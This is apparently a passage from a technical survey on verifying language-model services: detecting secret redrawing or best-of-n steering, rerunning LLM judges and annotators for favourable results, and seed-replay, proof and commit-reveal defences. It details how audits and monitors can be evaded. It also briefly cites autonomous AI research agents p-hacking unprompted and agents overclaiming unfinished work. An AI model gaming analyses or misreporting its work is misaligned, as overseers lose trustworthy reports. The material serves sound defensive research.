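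The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the overall shift. It is the average, over delivered answers, of the logarithm of $\pi^{(n)}(y)/\pi(y)$, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi\right) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms. To see where this comes from, suppose there are very many possible outputs, each of them unlikely. A draw's rank by score is then spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ such ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

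$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this value, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, no two outputs with the same score, and a finite number of possible outputs. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the true divergence is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ below the bound, so the formula is nearly exact for long answers. For short answers, it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

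The bound is 0.81 for five draws and 3.62 for 100. In the insurance example many answers share the same score, so the proof's conditions don't hold, but a direct calculation gives 0.52. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to the Rényi divergences, a family that gives increasing weight to the largest ratios. At the end of the family where that weight is greatest, the bound becomes $\log n$, which is the $n$-times limit again.

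### Why one delivered answer looks normal

These limits also restrict how much a single answer can reveal. Suppose a claimant thinks there is a 1% chance that the insurer is redrawing, and knows that the model would reject the claim 20% of the time. A rejection should then raise that suspicion only to 3.3%. With up to five draws, no analysis of the answer can raise the odds of redrawing more than fivefold.

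The insurer in this example accepts the first rejection however the model phrases it, so the rejections it delivers read exactly like ordinary ones. They contain reasons the model does give, and someone who reran the model could easily get a similar answer.

A signed receipt wouldn't help the claimant either. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that model services sign each answer together with its request, so that users can detect tampering in transit. Guan says explicitly that the signature doesn't prove the provider behaved honestly beyond what it signed. An operator could still draw four answers and sign only the last, without disclosing the other three.

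### What outside tests can detect

Redrawing is easier to detect from many answers than from one. If the claimant could submit the same claim ten times, an honest insurer would have only a 3% chance of rejecting it five or more times, while the redrawing insurer would have a 93% chance. But to detect redrawing this way, the claimant would have to know how often an honest insurer would reject the claim, and the insurer would have to treat all ten requests alike.

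An auditor can learn what honest answers look like by collecting them from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) takes about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a service and the same number from a reference, which can be the model's released weights, run by the auditor, or the same service at an earlier date. The test compares answers in pairs and counts the positions where they match. If answers from the two sources match each other less often than answers from the same source do, the distributions differ. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected the change about that often. In 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

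Gao and colleagues didn't test selection among draws. A steered verdict may be only a few words in a long answer, so it might barely affect a comparison made position by position. An auditor can compare the verdicts themselves, since the method works with any feature of the answers, but must first know which slant to look for.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one answer from the service for each of 100 prompts. The auditor also draws 100 answers per prompt from a local copy of the model and uses that copy's token probabilities to score how predictable each answer's tokens are. If the service runs the same model honestly, each of its answers should be equally likely to take any rank among the local ones.

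This test would quickly detect an operator who always delivered the most predictable of five draws, because 67% of the delivered answers would rank in the most predictable fifth. If the operator's preference has nothing to do with predictability, the ranks stay evenly spread, and the test can't detect the selection however many prompts it uses.

An auditor without a reference can still query the same service repeatedly to measure how often it gives each verdict and whether that rate changes over time. But if the operator has always steered the verdicts, the rate will look stable, and a 67% rejection rate isn't suspicious unless the auditor knows it should be 20%.

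| Test | Data needed | Selection it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About ten answers per prompt from the service, and as many from released weights or an earlier date | Selection that changes a few words, or that was already in the earlier answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt from the service; open weights, token probabilities and 100 local draws per prompt | Selection unrelated to how predictable the answer is |
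| Repeated queries | Many answers to the same question over time | Steering that never changes, or that stops when a question is repeated |

Occasional redrawing is hard to detect, even if the auditor measures the right feature and knows how often it would appear without redraws. Suppose the model would reject 20% of claims and the operator redraws for only one claim in ten. The overall share of rejections rises to 24.7%, and an auditor needs about 560 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the operator redraws for one claim in a hundred, the share is 20.5% and the auditor needs about 56,000 answers, a hundred times as many.

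Targeted selection can escape detection at any sample size. The insurer could redraw only for claims above a certain amount, or never for accounts that keep asking the same question. Gao and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia, programming tasks and general instructions as prompts, and an insurer would have no reason to steer the answers to any of those. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed their test to work with ordinary-looking prompts, so that a provider can't easily recognise an audit. Their simulated provider substituted another model on a random share of queries, and they acknowledge that they didn't test a provider who knows the method and chooses which prompts to treat differently.

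A failed test doesn't prove steering either. An operator also changes the distribution of answers by using best-of-n to improve quality or by compressing the model to save money. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider has many more acceptable outputs under a test of distributions than under a check against a shared seed, which leaves very few.

Auditors have documented services that don't behave as advertised, including the 11 that Gao and colleagues flagged. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. These findings concern altered or substituted models, and none of this work documents an operator secretly redrawing to steer a decision. Such steering is clearly possible, and these tests would probably miss it, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that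 it doesn't happen.

### Rerunning a judge or annotator until the result suits

Many people now use models to judge which of two answers is better or to label texts for research. Whoever runs a model judge can rerun it and report the result they like, even at temperature 0.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0, keeping the answers, instructions and model version fixed. From one run to the next, 21.2% of the outcomes changed between win, tie and loss. The total score moved by only about one point out of 100 because most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, for example, 56 outcomes moved in one model's favour and 49 against it.

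The potential gain therefore depends on whether someone selects whole runs or individual outcomes. Publishing the better of those two runs would add 1.2 points. Taking the better outcome for each prompt would improve 56 of the first run's outcomes, about one in nine, and worsen none. Selecting whole runs can still matter on a crowded leaderboard, since three identical runs would have ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

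Verdicts changed most often when the two answers were close. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when a separate run had scored the answers as exactly tied, and about 5% of the time when the difference was clearest. But a verdict can also change when one answer is plainly wrong. In one programming task, one model's program failed all three examples in the prompt and the other's passed them all. The judge decisively preferred the failing program in May and reversed its verdict in August.

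Some judge models are much less consistent than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of individual verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the candidates. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, the same models made the top three, the top five and every other cutoff in all ten runs, so an operator would have gained little by rerunning the whole leaderboard. With the less stable Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

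Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models to compare pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1. On 8 of the 29 questions, each judge went against its majority verdict more than 20% of the time. Someone who disliked the majority verdict on one of those questions would have more than a 67% chance of getting a different one within five tries. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of these reversals come from the judges' preference for whichever answer they saw first. A user who chooses the order can exploit that preference too.

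Newer judges can be much steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agents' reports eight times each to see whether they admitted to unfinished work. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. But 69 reports, or 8.9%, received different verdicts across the eight draws, so a user who redraws selectively could change the verdict on more reports than the 2.3% disagreement rate suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar difference in steadiness between graders. About 3% of one specialised grader's verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once in five passes, all of them close to its threshold. Luna, a language model, reversed its verdict on 11 of 82 items when it judged them twice.

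A majority vote makes the result more stable. In Yagubyan's data, 11 votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time on average. But the user has to fix the number of votes beforehand, like any other stopping rule.

For researchers who use models to label data, the best measurements concern the choice of model and prompt rather than repeated draws. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A researcher free to choose the model and prompt could have found a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed. They could also have hidden 98.1% of the true effects and reversed the direction of 68.3%. These figures are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt. If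 each combination gave a false effect 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 99% of the time.

Baumann and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0 and didn't measure the effect of rerunning the same set-up. Rerunning would probably have a much smaller effect than changing the set-up, because random errors in thousands of labels largely cancel, as they did in Yorke's totals. It would matter most for results close to the significance threshold, where even honest choices of set-up led to wrong conclusions nearly 70% of the time.

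*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* describes a hypothetical nutrition researcher who rewords the prompt, adjusts the temperature and reruns the annotator until an intervention appears to work. The paper's remedy, committing to use a model that doesn't exist yet, stopped 73.9% of the successful manipulations in one task and 72.7% in another. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a manipulation that succeeded only by luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time. In that task, a manipulation counted as successful if the annotator chose the desired answer for at least 53 of 100 pairs, which blind guessing would achieve 31% of the time.

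Other papers, including *Prompt-Hacking* (2025), warn of the same danger without showing that anyone has exploited it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents independently analysed the same data and reached different conclusions. Changing an agent's persona or underlying model shifted the results, even among analyses that passed a check of their methods, so a researcher could run a hundred such analyses and publish only the one they preferred.

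None of these studies documents a person rerunning a judge or annotator until they got the result they wanted. The closest evidence of misuse is in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, which cites two studies where autonomous AI research systems frequently tuned their analyses to get significant results without being told to.

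## Checking an output against a fixed seed

A verifier who knows the seed can check a single answer instead of comparing many with a distribution, because the seed leaves an honest operator almost no choice of output. An operator who redraws with a different seed will fail this check unless the answer is very short. (An operator who chooses the seed can redraw first and name the seed afterwards, which is a separate problem.)

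### Exact replay

The strictest check is to run the model again and require the same result bit for bit. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists what has to match: the prompt, the seed, the model's code and weights, the engine version, the type of GPU and the way GPUs share the work. The kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, also have to match, because two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. The verifier can't recreate the state of the operator's server when it produced the original output, including the other requests in the batch. An engine is *batch-invariant* if those other requests don't affect its output. The engine SGLang is not batch-invariant in its standard mode. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on the server, its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

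A server may also vary its work by splitting a long prompt into chunks, reusing stored results from an earlier request with the same opening, or processing several tokens together instead of one at a time. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a broader definition of determinism, under which two requests with the same prompt and sampler state must give identical logits and tokens at every position both reach, however the server schedules them.

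As of 2026, the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang both offer a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and lists the tested models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a start-up flag that turns on this mode and sets the seed to 42 for requests that don't specify one.

Qin and colleagues tested both modes by comparing complete sets of logits. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison, and so did SGLang's with one of its two attention kernels. With the other kernel, the logits stayed identical whenever the batch changed, but generating a text and then reading it gave matching logits in only 3 of 384 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list, both engines had mismatches of every kind tested. A tiny difference in the logits rarely changes a token. But a verifier who reads the finished text,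 which is much faster than generating it, can't always expect identical logits.

Deterministic inference has also been slow. In 2025, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for the original routines from Thinking Machines. *LLM-42* found that a single deterministic request cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that, on models spread over four GPUs, each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as usual in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's.

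These modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the faster kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes only the batch-dependent values that the engine uses to choose among them. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard engine. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time. Exact replay is therefore becoming practical, but the verifier still needs the same kind of GPU and a record of the operator's kernel choices.

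### Token-DiFR, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR for verifiers whose hardware or software doesn't exactly match the operator's. It tolerates small rounding differences and looks for larger ones.

1. The operator and verifier agree on the model, settings, sampling software and seed, and the operator generates the text as usual.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the logits $\ell_i$ at every position.
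3. From the seed, the verifier recomputes the Gumbel noise $g_i$ for each candidate token and adds it to the logits: $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$, where $T$ is the temperature. The token with the highest total is the expected one.
4. The verifier subtracts the claimed token's total from the expected token's total. The score is zero if they are the same token. It is infinite if the verifier's top-k or top-p filter had removed the claimed token, so the verifier caps all scores at a maximum.
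5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

In the second step, the verifier always uses the operator's earlier tokens as context. If rounding flips one token, the verifier can still check the next one, whereas a text it generated itself might diverge completely from the operator's after the flip.

The single pass also saves computing time. Karvonen and colleagues say that models often read text three to five times as fast as they generate it. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference, but its formula counts only the prompt's share of the tokens, and the verifier has to process the output too. A safer estimate, based on the reading speeds above, is a fifth to a third.

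In the toy example of the customer-support agent, escalating the case had the highest total at temperature 1, 2.85 against 2.31 for looking up the order, so the verifier expects an escalation. The token scores 0 if the operator's text escalates the case and 2.85 − 2.31 = 0.54 if it looks up the order.

Suppose the noise for looking up the order had been 0.34 instead of −0.19. Looking up the order would then total 2.84, and a rounding difference of 0.02 on the operator's hardware could put it ahead of escalating. The verifier would still expect an escalation, but the mismatch would score only 0.01. A count of matching tokens would treat both mismatches the same.

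### How much text the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of an honest operator's tokens match the verifier's. The match rate was about 99% for two models with 8 billion parameters. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was practically 100% on the verifier's own set-up, 97% on older GPUs and 95% with different inference software.

These rates are less impressive than they sound, because 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens and 76% of Llama 3.1 8B's still matched when the operator used the wrong seed. At most positions one token is so likely that any seed will select it, so nearly all the evidence about the seed comes from the few uncertain positions.

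The next table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The AUC is the chance that a batch of tokens from a misconfigured operator scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *4-bit weights* means the operator stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
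| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.77 |

A verifier can therefore detect a wrong seed from a single answer of ordinary length. Detecting the use of 4-bit weights takes about 300 tokens, or closer to 1,000 if no more than 1% of honest batches can trigger a false alarm.

The results for temperature were poor partly because the honest runs in this comparison came from two types of GPU, whose rounding differences hid the small change in temperature. When the operator and verifier used the same GPUs and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest errors tested.

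Differences in software can cause worse confusion. An honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the HuggingFace library had an average score of 0.06, while a run with 4-bit weights averaged 0.05 (excluding tokens removed by the filters). Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main results for this model because users may reasonably regard such a large difference as a real deviation. But a verifier who hadn't calibrated for that software could accuse an honest operator.

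Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature 0, which requires no seed. Two services scored about as their advertised number formats would predict, and three diverged more. Two of those three were using an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of the difference. Audits at temperature 0 are easy to evade, because an operator can serve the correct model only for those requests.

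Averaging can miss an operator who changes one decisive word. Suppose the operator forces one token with a score of 0.54 and follows the agreed seed everywhere else. Over a 300-token answer, this raises the average by only 0.0018. Individual scores in the honest Llama runs had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the average over 300 tokens would normally vary by about 0.0023. The verifier could check the highest score instead, but based on the same runs, 3% to 26% of honest answers of this length would also contain a score of 0.54 or more. A single answer's scores would therefore not prove tampering, though repeated audits could expose the practice, and exact replay would catch the change immediately.

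### Activation fingerprints

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its logits. An operator can send a compressed record of them with the text, and a verifier who has the weights can recompute them in one pass and check them against the record. TOPLOC records the 128 largest final-layer activations once every 32 tokens, using 258 bytes each time. Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Activation-DiFR, uses a shared random projection to reduce the activations to a few numbers, then measures the distance between the operator's numbers and the verifier's. It needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

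Comparing these fingerprints detects a changed model much faster than comparing tokens. Activation-DiFR identified 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, because activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same.

Valid fingerprints don't show how the operator chose the text. An operator could write an answer by hand, run the correct model over it and send valid fingerprints. It could also make five draws and deliver the one it preferred, since all five would have valid fingerprints. In measurements with false alarms limited to 1%, Activation-DiFR detected a wrong seed barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51 after 16 tokens.

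*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the verifier to rerun the model. The operator commits to the model's activations and later proves their values at points the verifier chooses. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the operator's inference time, and checking took 0.12% of inference time. The researchers note that the checks don't show where the output came from, so the same gap remains.

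### Proofs when the weights are secret

Replay, Token-DiFR, and the DiFR and TOPLOC fingerprints require the weights, which customers of closed models don't have. An operator can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that a computation with those weights produced the answer.

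*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies this to a model running in its normal number format. The operator commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The engine records intermediate values while it answers, and a separate program later proves a random sample of the work. An accepted proof supports the claim that the operator holds a record of a computation that follows the committed configuration and leads to this answer. The claim allows for errors, as long as the share of the computation outside the rounding tolerance is below a threshold σ and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule is below a threshold ρ.

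Both thresholds are 0.5 by default. Song acknowledges that an operator could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still be accepted, but reasons that cheating to save money, such as by substituting a smaller model, usually affects much more than half of the computation. This doesn't help a customer worried about steering, since one token can decide whether an insurer pays a claim. Song's guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output and operators who keep changing their own random input until they like the result.

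The number of samples follows from the thresholds. If half the items in a pool are bad, 105 random samples all miss them with probability $2^{-105}$. The operator can restart the proof to get different samples, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, which leaves a chance of at most $2^{-41}$ that any attempt misses every bad item. With three pools, the full proof needs 315 samples. Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times slower.

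On one GPU, proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450.2 seconds. That run used 153 samples chosen with an external seed, which gives a weaker guarantee than the full 315. Song has not yet proved that this faster version keeps the weights secret. The one-time setup proof for the same model took 3,623.7 seconds, about an hour. A proof for a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.49 seconds, but it covered a narrower claim and used public weights.

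Anthropic's FlashProve makes different compromises. It keeps the weights secret and works with a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4. *Maverick* (2026) reports that proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds and that verification takes about 21 seconds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve doesn't check sampling.

Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random sampling from a seed the operator didn't choose. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds, and the verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights. But the proofs gradually reveal the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg recommends the system only for open models. Like FlashProve, Sable requires a version of the model that uses only integers. At temperature 0, that version chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard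 text. The proof therefore applies to the original service only if the operator switches to the integer version.

Partial proofs can handle large models sooner, but an operator may be able to retry them too. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. They always proved the first and last chunks and chose the other three at random, so a single false chunk in between had a 1.9% chance of being checked. If the operator's own record determines which chunks the verifier checks, the operator can fabricate a record, see which chunks are selected and start again. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore require a random challenge from outside, issued only after the operator has committed to one record.

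*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by auditing only some requests. The operator commits to its model in advance, then to the logits behind each answer. It keeps about 1 KB of data per token, which it can delete if nobody requests an audit within a set period.

### Trusted hardware

An operator can also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a report of the code it loaded. This keeps the weights secret and avoids spending minutes generating a proof. If the program includes the sampler and takes its seed from outside, the report can cover sampling as well as the model and settings.

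With trusted hardware, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of a mathematical proof. Song notes that this means relying on the maker's signing keys and firmware. Song also warns about side channels, where an attacker learns secrets from signals such as timing, and Wang and colleagues raise the same concern. The method also depends on particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Song. Customers who refuse to trust the chip maker have no equally complete alternative yet. For closed models today, trusted hardware is probably more practical than FlashProve-Next, which takes minutes for a tiny model and leaves half of the tokens outside its guarantee.

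| Method | What the verifier needs | Model | Settings | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Weights, seed, and matching hardware, software and kernels | Exact match | Exact match | The text follows from the seed |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed, sampling software and honest runs for calibration | Detects 4-bit weights in about 300 tokens | Detects large changes; small ones need matched hardware | Detects a wrong seed in about 100 tokens, but can miss one forced token |
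| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Weights and the operator's fingerprints, but no seed | Detects 4-bit weights in a few tokens | Detects changes in number format, not temperature | Nothing |
| Sable | A commitment to open weights, the seed and a proof | Exact, for an integer version | Exact | Every token follows from the seed |
| FlashProve-Next | A commitment to secret weights and a proof | More than half of the computation is within tolerance | Matches the committed prompts and sampling rule, within the same thresholds | More than half of the tokens follow the rule |
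| Trusted hardware | A signed report and trust in the chip maker | The model the signed program loads | Whatever the program fixes | Covered if the program includes the sampler and seed |

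## Showing that the delivered draw was the only one

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example runs exactly the model it advertises and publishes the seed with every answer. The model would reject a borderline claim in 20% of draws. If the insurer picks the seeds itself, it can privately try them until one produces a rejection, which takes five tries on average, and publish only that seed. A claimant who replays the model with the published seed gets the same rejection, word for word. A complete zero-knowledge proof would pass too, because the answer does follow from the seed. Cryptographers call this kind of search grinding.

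Making everyone use the same public seed doesn't help. If every operator used 42, SGLang's default, the insurer couldn't choose the seed. But anyone with the weights could then reword a claim until that seed led to a payment, and the insurer could adjust its hidden instructions until it led to a rejection.

Designers of verification systems know about this gap. FlashProve-Next explicitly leaves such grinding outside its guarantee. Its operator commits to a secret sampling key but also draws a fresh random number, or nonce, for every attempt. The client supplies a nonce too, which according to Song stops the operator from passing off an old answer as a new one, but the operator can still abandon an attempt and start another with a fresh nonce. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) assume that the randomness is trusted and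 tied to the request, and that retries are limited and open to audit.

### Older cases of selected randomness

Cryptographers had the same problem with the constants in their standards. An elliptic curve used for encryption is an equation containing a constant, and whoever picks the constant might secretly know that it makes the curve easy to break. Several standards therefore recommend computing the constant by hashing a public seed, and many of them call the result "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team objects that people who check such a curve verify only the hash, not how the seed was chosen.

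To demonstrate this, the team generated roughly 250 such curves in about two days on 41 graphics cards. It presented three whose constants begin with the characters BADA55EC. A random constant has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of beginning that way. According to SafeCurves, a website about elliptic-curve security, the team kept generating seeds until a curve met all the security criteria. Someone who secretly knew how to break one curve in a trillion could search for a breakable curve the same way and publish it as "verifiably random", though the search would take more computing.

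A check also helps only if someone performs it. The Brainpool standard of 2005 came with data for verifying that its curves were pseudorandom. The BADA55 Research Team discovered that the standard's procedure had not produced any of its curves below 512 bits. Apparently nobody had tried to verify them before.

Public lotteries have the same weakness. The US State Department selects applicants for diversity visas by lottery, and an applicant who sees only the results can't tell whether officials ran the draw once or ran it ten times and kept the list they liked.

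Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) gives a remedy for a similar case, an airport that searches passengers at random. In this scheme, the US Transportation Security Administration picks a secret number R each morning and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number S, and R + S is the day's key. A fixed formula uses the key and a passenger's name to decide whether to search that passenger. At the end of the day the agency reveals R so that passengers can check their results. R stays secret until then, so passengers can't predict a search, and the agency can't pick its targets because it committed to R before the dice roll.

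### A protocol for a single draw

The same idea works for a language model, though the operator has more to fix beforehand.

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, hidden instructions, sampling rule, settings and software version. This stops it from switching to a more obliging model or prompt later.
2. The client sends a request. The operator signs a receipt containing a case number, a hash of the complete input, and a commitment to a random number R. This stops it from changing the input or R once it knows the rest of the seed.
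3. The client sends a random number C, or both sides wait for a public random value whose source and time the receipt specifies. Until then the operator can't compute the seed, so it can't find out by private draws which answer it will have to deliver.
4. The operator hashes R, C, the receipt and the model commitment together to get the seed. This stops it from reusing a convenient seed from another case.
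5. The operator makes one draw and delivers the answer along with R. The client checks R against the commitment, recomputes the seed, and checks the answer by replay or proof. This exposes an answer drawn with any other seed.
6. The operator records the case number and the outcome in a public log, including failures. This lets others notice if it abandons a draw and opens a new case.

The commitment to R can be a hash of R and a long random salt. The salt prevents anyone from finding R by guessing, and the operator can't find a different number with the same hash. If the model is closed, R can stay secret as long as the proof also covers the calculation of the seed.

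The reason this works is easiest to see when the two numbers are added, as at the airport. Both lie between 0 and $2^{256}-1$, and the sum wraps around to 0 when it exceeds $2^{256}-1$. For any R the operator chooses, each possible seed then corresponds to exactly one value of C. If C is uniformly random and independent of R, so is the seed, and the model rejects the claim 20% of the time whatever the operator does. Hashing gives the same result if the hash behaves like a random function.

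The order is essential because if the client sent C together with the request, the operator could try many values of R before committing to one. C also has to be long. If it were a single die roll, the operator, which already knows the request, could look for an R that leads to a rejection on at least four of the six faces, and about one R in 59 does. Song requires the client's nonce to be at least 128 bits, which would rule out this search.

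R protects the operator from its clients. If the seed came from C alone, a claimant with a copy of the weights could privately try values of C until one led to a payment.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent from model training. In its scheme, the trainer must use designated seeds so that a verifier can repeat randomly chosen stages of the training. Including the trainer's identity in the seeds also keeps others from claiming the work as their own.

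The fifth step is only as strict as its check. A verifier that tolerates rounding has to accept either token when two are nearly tied, and an operator can exploit this. Song bounds this effect at temperature 1. If the engine computes logits with 32 bits, an operator could raise a token's probability from 20% to at most about 20.2%. With 16-bit logits, the limit is between 25% and 34%. (These figures assume that no other likely token is in the same group of 32 tokens in FlashProve-Next's sampler.) Song therefore requires 32-bit logits. Exact replay removes the tolerance.

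### Where the later value comes from

A random number from the client is the simplest choice and adds only one message. It convinces the client, but not an outsider who suspects that the client and operator are working together.

A *beacon* can convince outsiders too, because it publishes a new random value at regular intervals. The drand network publishes one every three seconds, and nobody can predict or bias the values unless enough of its nodes collude. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand to decide which items of a private dataset its owner must reveal. The owner commits to every item and registers the commitment with several independent servers. The beacon value published two rounds later selects the items. A server rejects any registration that arrives less than a second before that value is due, so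 the owner can't backdate a commitment as long as one of the required servers is honest. In a chatbot, this rule would delay each answer by three to six seconds.

The commitment has to name the beacon round. Karamuk and colleagues tested the alternative, in which each of three servers uses the first round after it receives the commitment. When the arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers used different rounds in about half of the trials, which would give a dishonest operator two seeds to choose from. When the commitment named the round, the servers used the same round in all 807 accepted registrations.

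A *verifiable random function* needs no wait or extra message. The operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which turns any input into a random-looking value and a proof that the value is correct. Each input has exactly one valid value, so the operator can't try several seeds for the same request. But *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the function is fixed once the public key is published. Someone who holds the secret key, or colludes with the holder, can calculate the values of many inputs and submit the input with the most favourable value. If the operator can change its hidden instructions, adding a single space gives it a new input and therefore a new seed.

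FlashProve-Next already commits the operator to a sampling key, which could play a similar role, but the fresh nonce for each attempt lets the operator choose among draws again. Song includes the nonce because clients could otherwise reuse one to probe the model's logits, and rejects a simple counter because it would reveal how many requests other customers send. A separate counter for each customer would avoid that leak and prevent the operator from trying different nonces until it got a draw it liked, as long as the operator couldn't skip numbers.

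Yeoh and colleagues propose a quantum alternative in which the hash of the latest blockchain block determines a set of random quantum circuits. A provider runs them on a quantum computer and posts the results before a deadline. A statistical test gives a score of about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and about 0 for ordinary software that guesses. Simulating the circuits properly would take too long, so a high enough score is evidence that the results are fresh and contain real randomness. A further step converts that randomness into a uniform random number.

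This removes the need to trust a group of beacon nodes, but checking the results takes a lot of computing. It also doesn't stop a client from starting several runs at once and presenting the best one, however random each run is. Yeoh and colleagues therefore have the verifier take the first result available after a specified time.

| Source of the later value | Who could still steer the seed | Main drawback |
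|---|---|---|
| Client's random number | Client and operator together | Doesn't convince outsiders |
| Beacon | Enough colluding beacon nodes | A wait of a few seconds |
| Verifiable random function | The key holder, by varying the input | The holder knows every seed in advance |
| Quantum sampling | Anyone allowed to choose among several runs | Needs a quantum computer and expensive checks |

Yeoh and colleagues classify beacons as not publicly verifiable, while Karamuk and colleagues rely on the fact that anyone can check drand's values afterwards. They mean different things by verifiability. Checking a drand value confirms that it is the one the network had to produce for that round, but can't rule out that a completely corrupt network knew it beforehand.

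For a private decision such as an insurance claim, the client's own number is enough. A beacon is worth the wait when a third party has to believe the result. The quantum method addresses a weakness in the source of randomness, but an operator usually has easier ways to cheat.

### Aborted draws

The operator sees the answer before anyone else. If it dislikes the answer, it can report a server failure and ask the client to submit the request again, with a new case number and a new seed. If nobody penalises the first $r$ failures, the operator has $r+1$ draws, and the arithmetic is the same as for secret redraws. The operator can promote a verdict by reporting failures until that verdict appears, or suppress one by reporting a failure whenever it appears.

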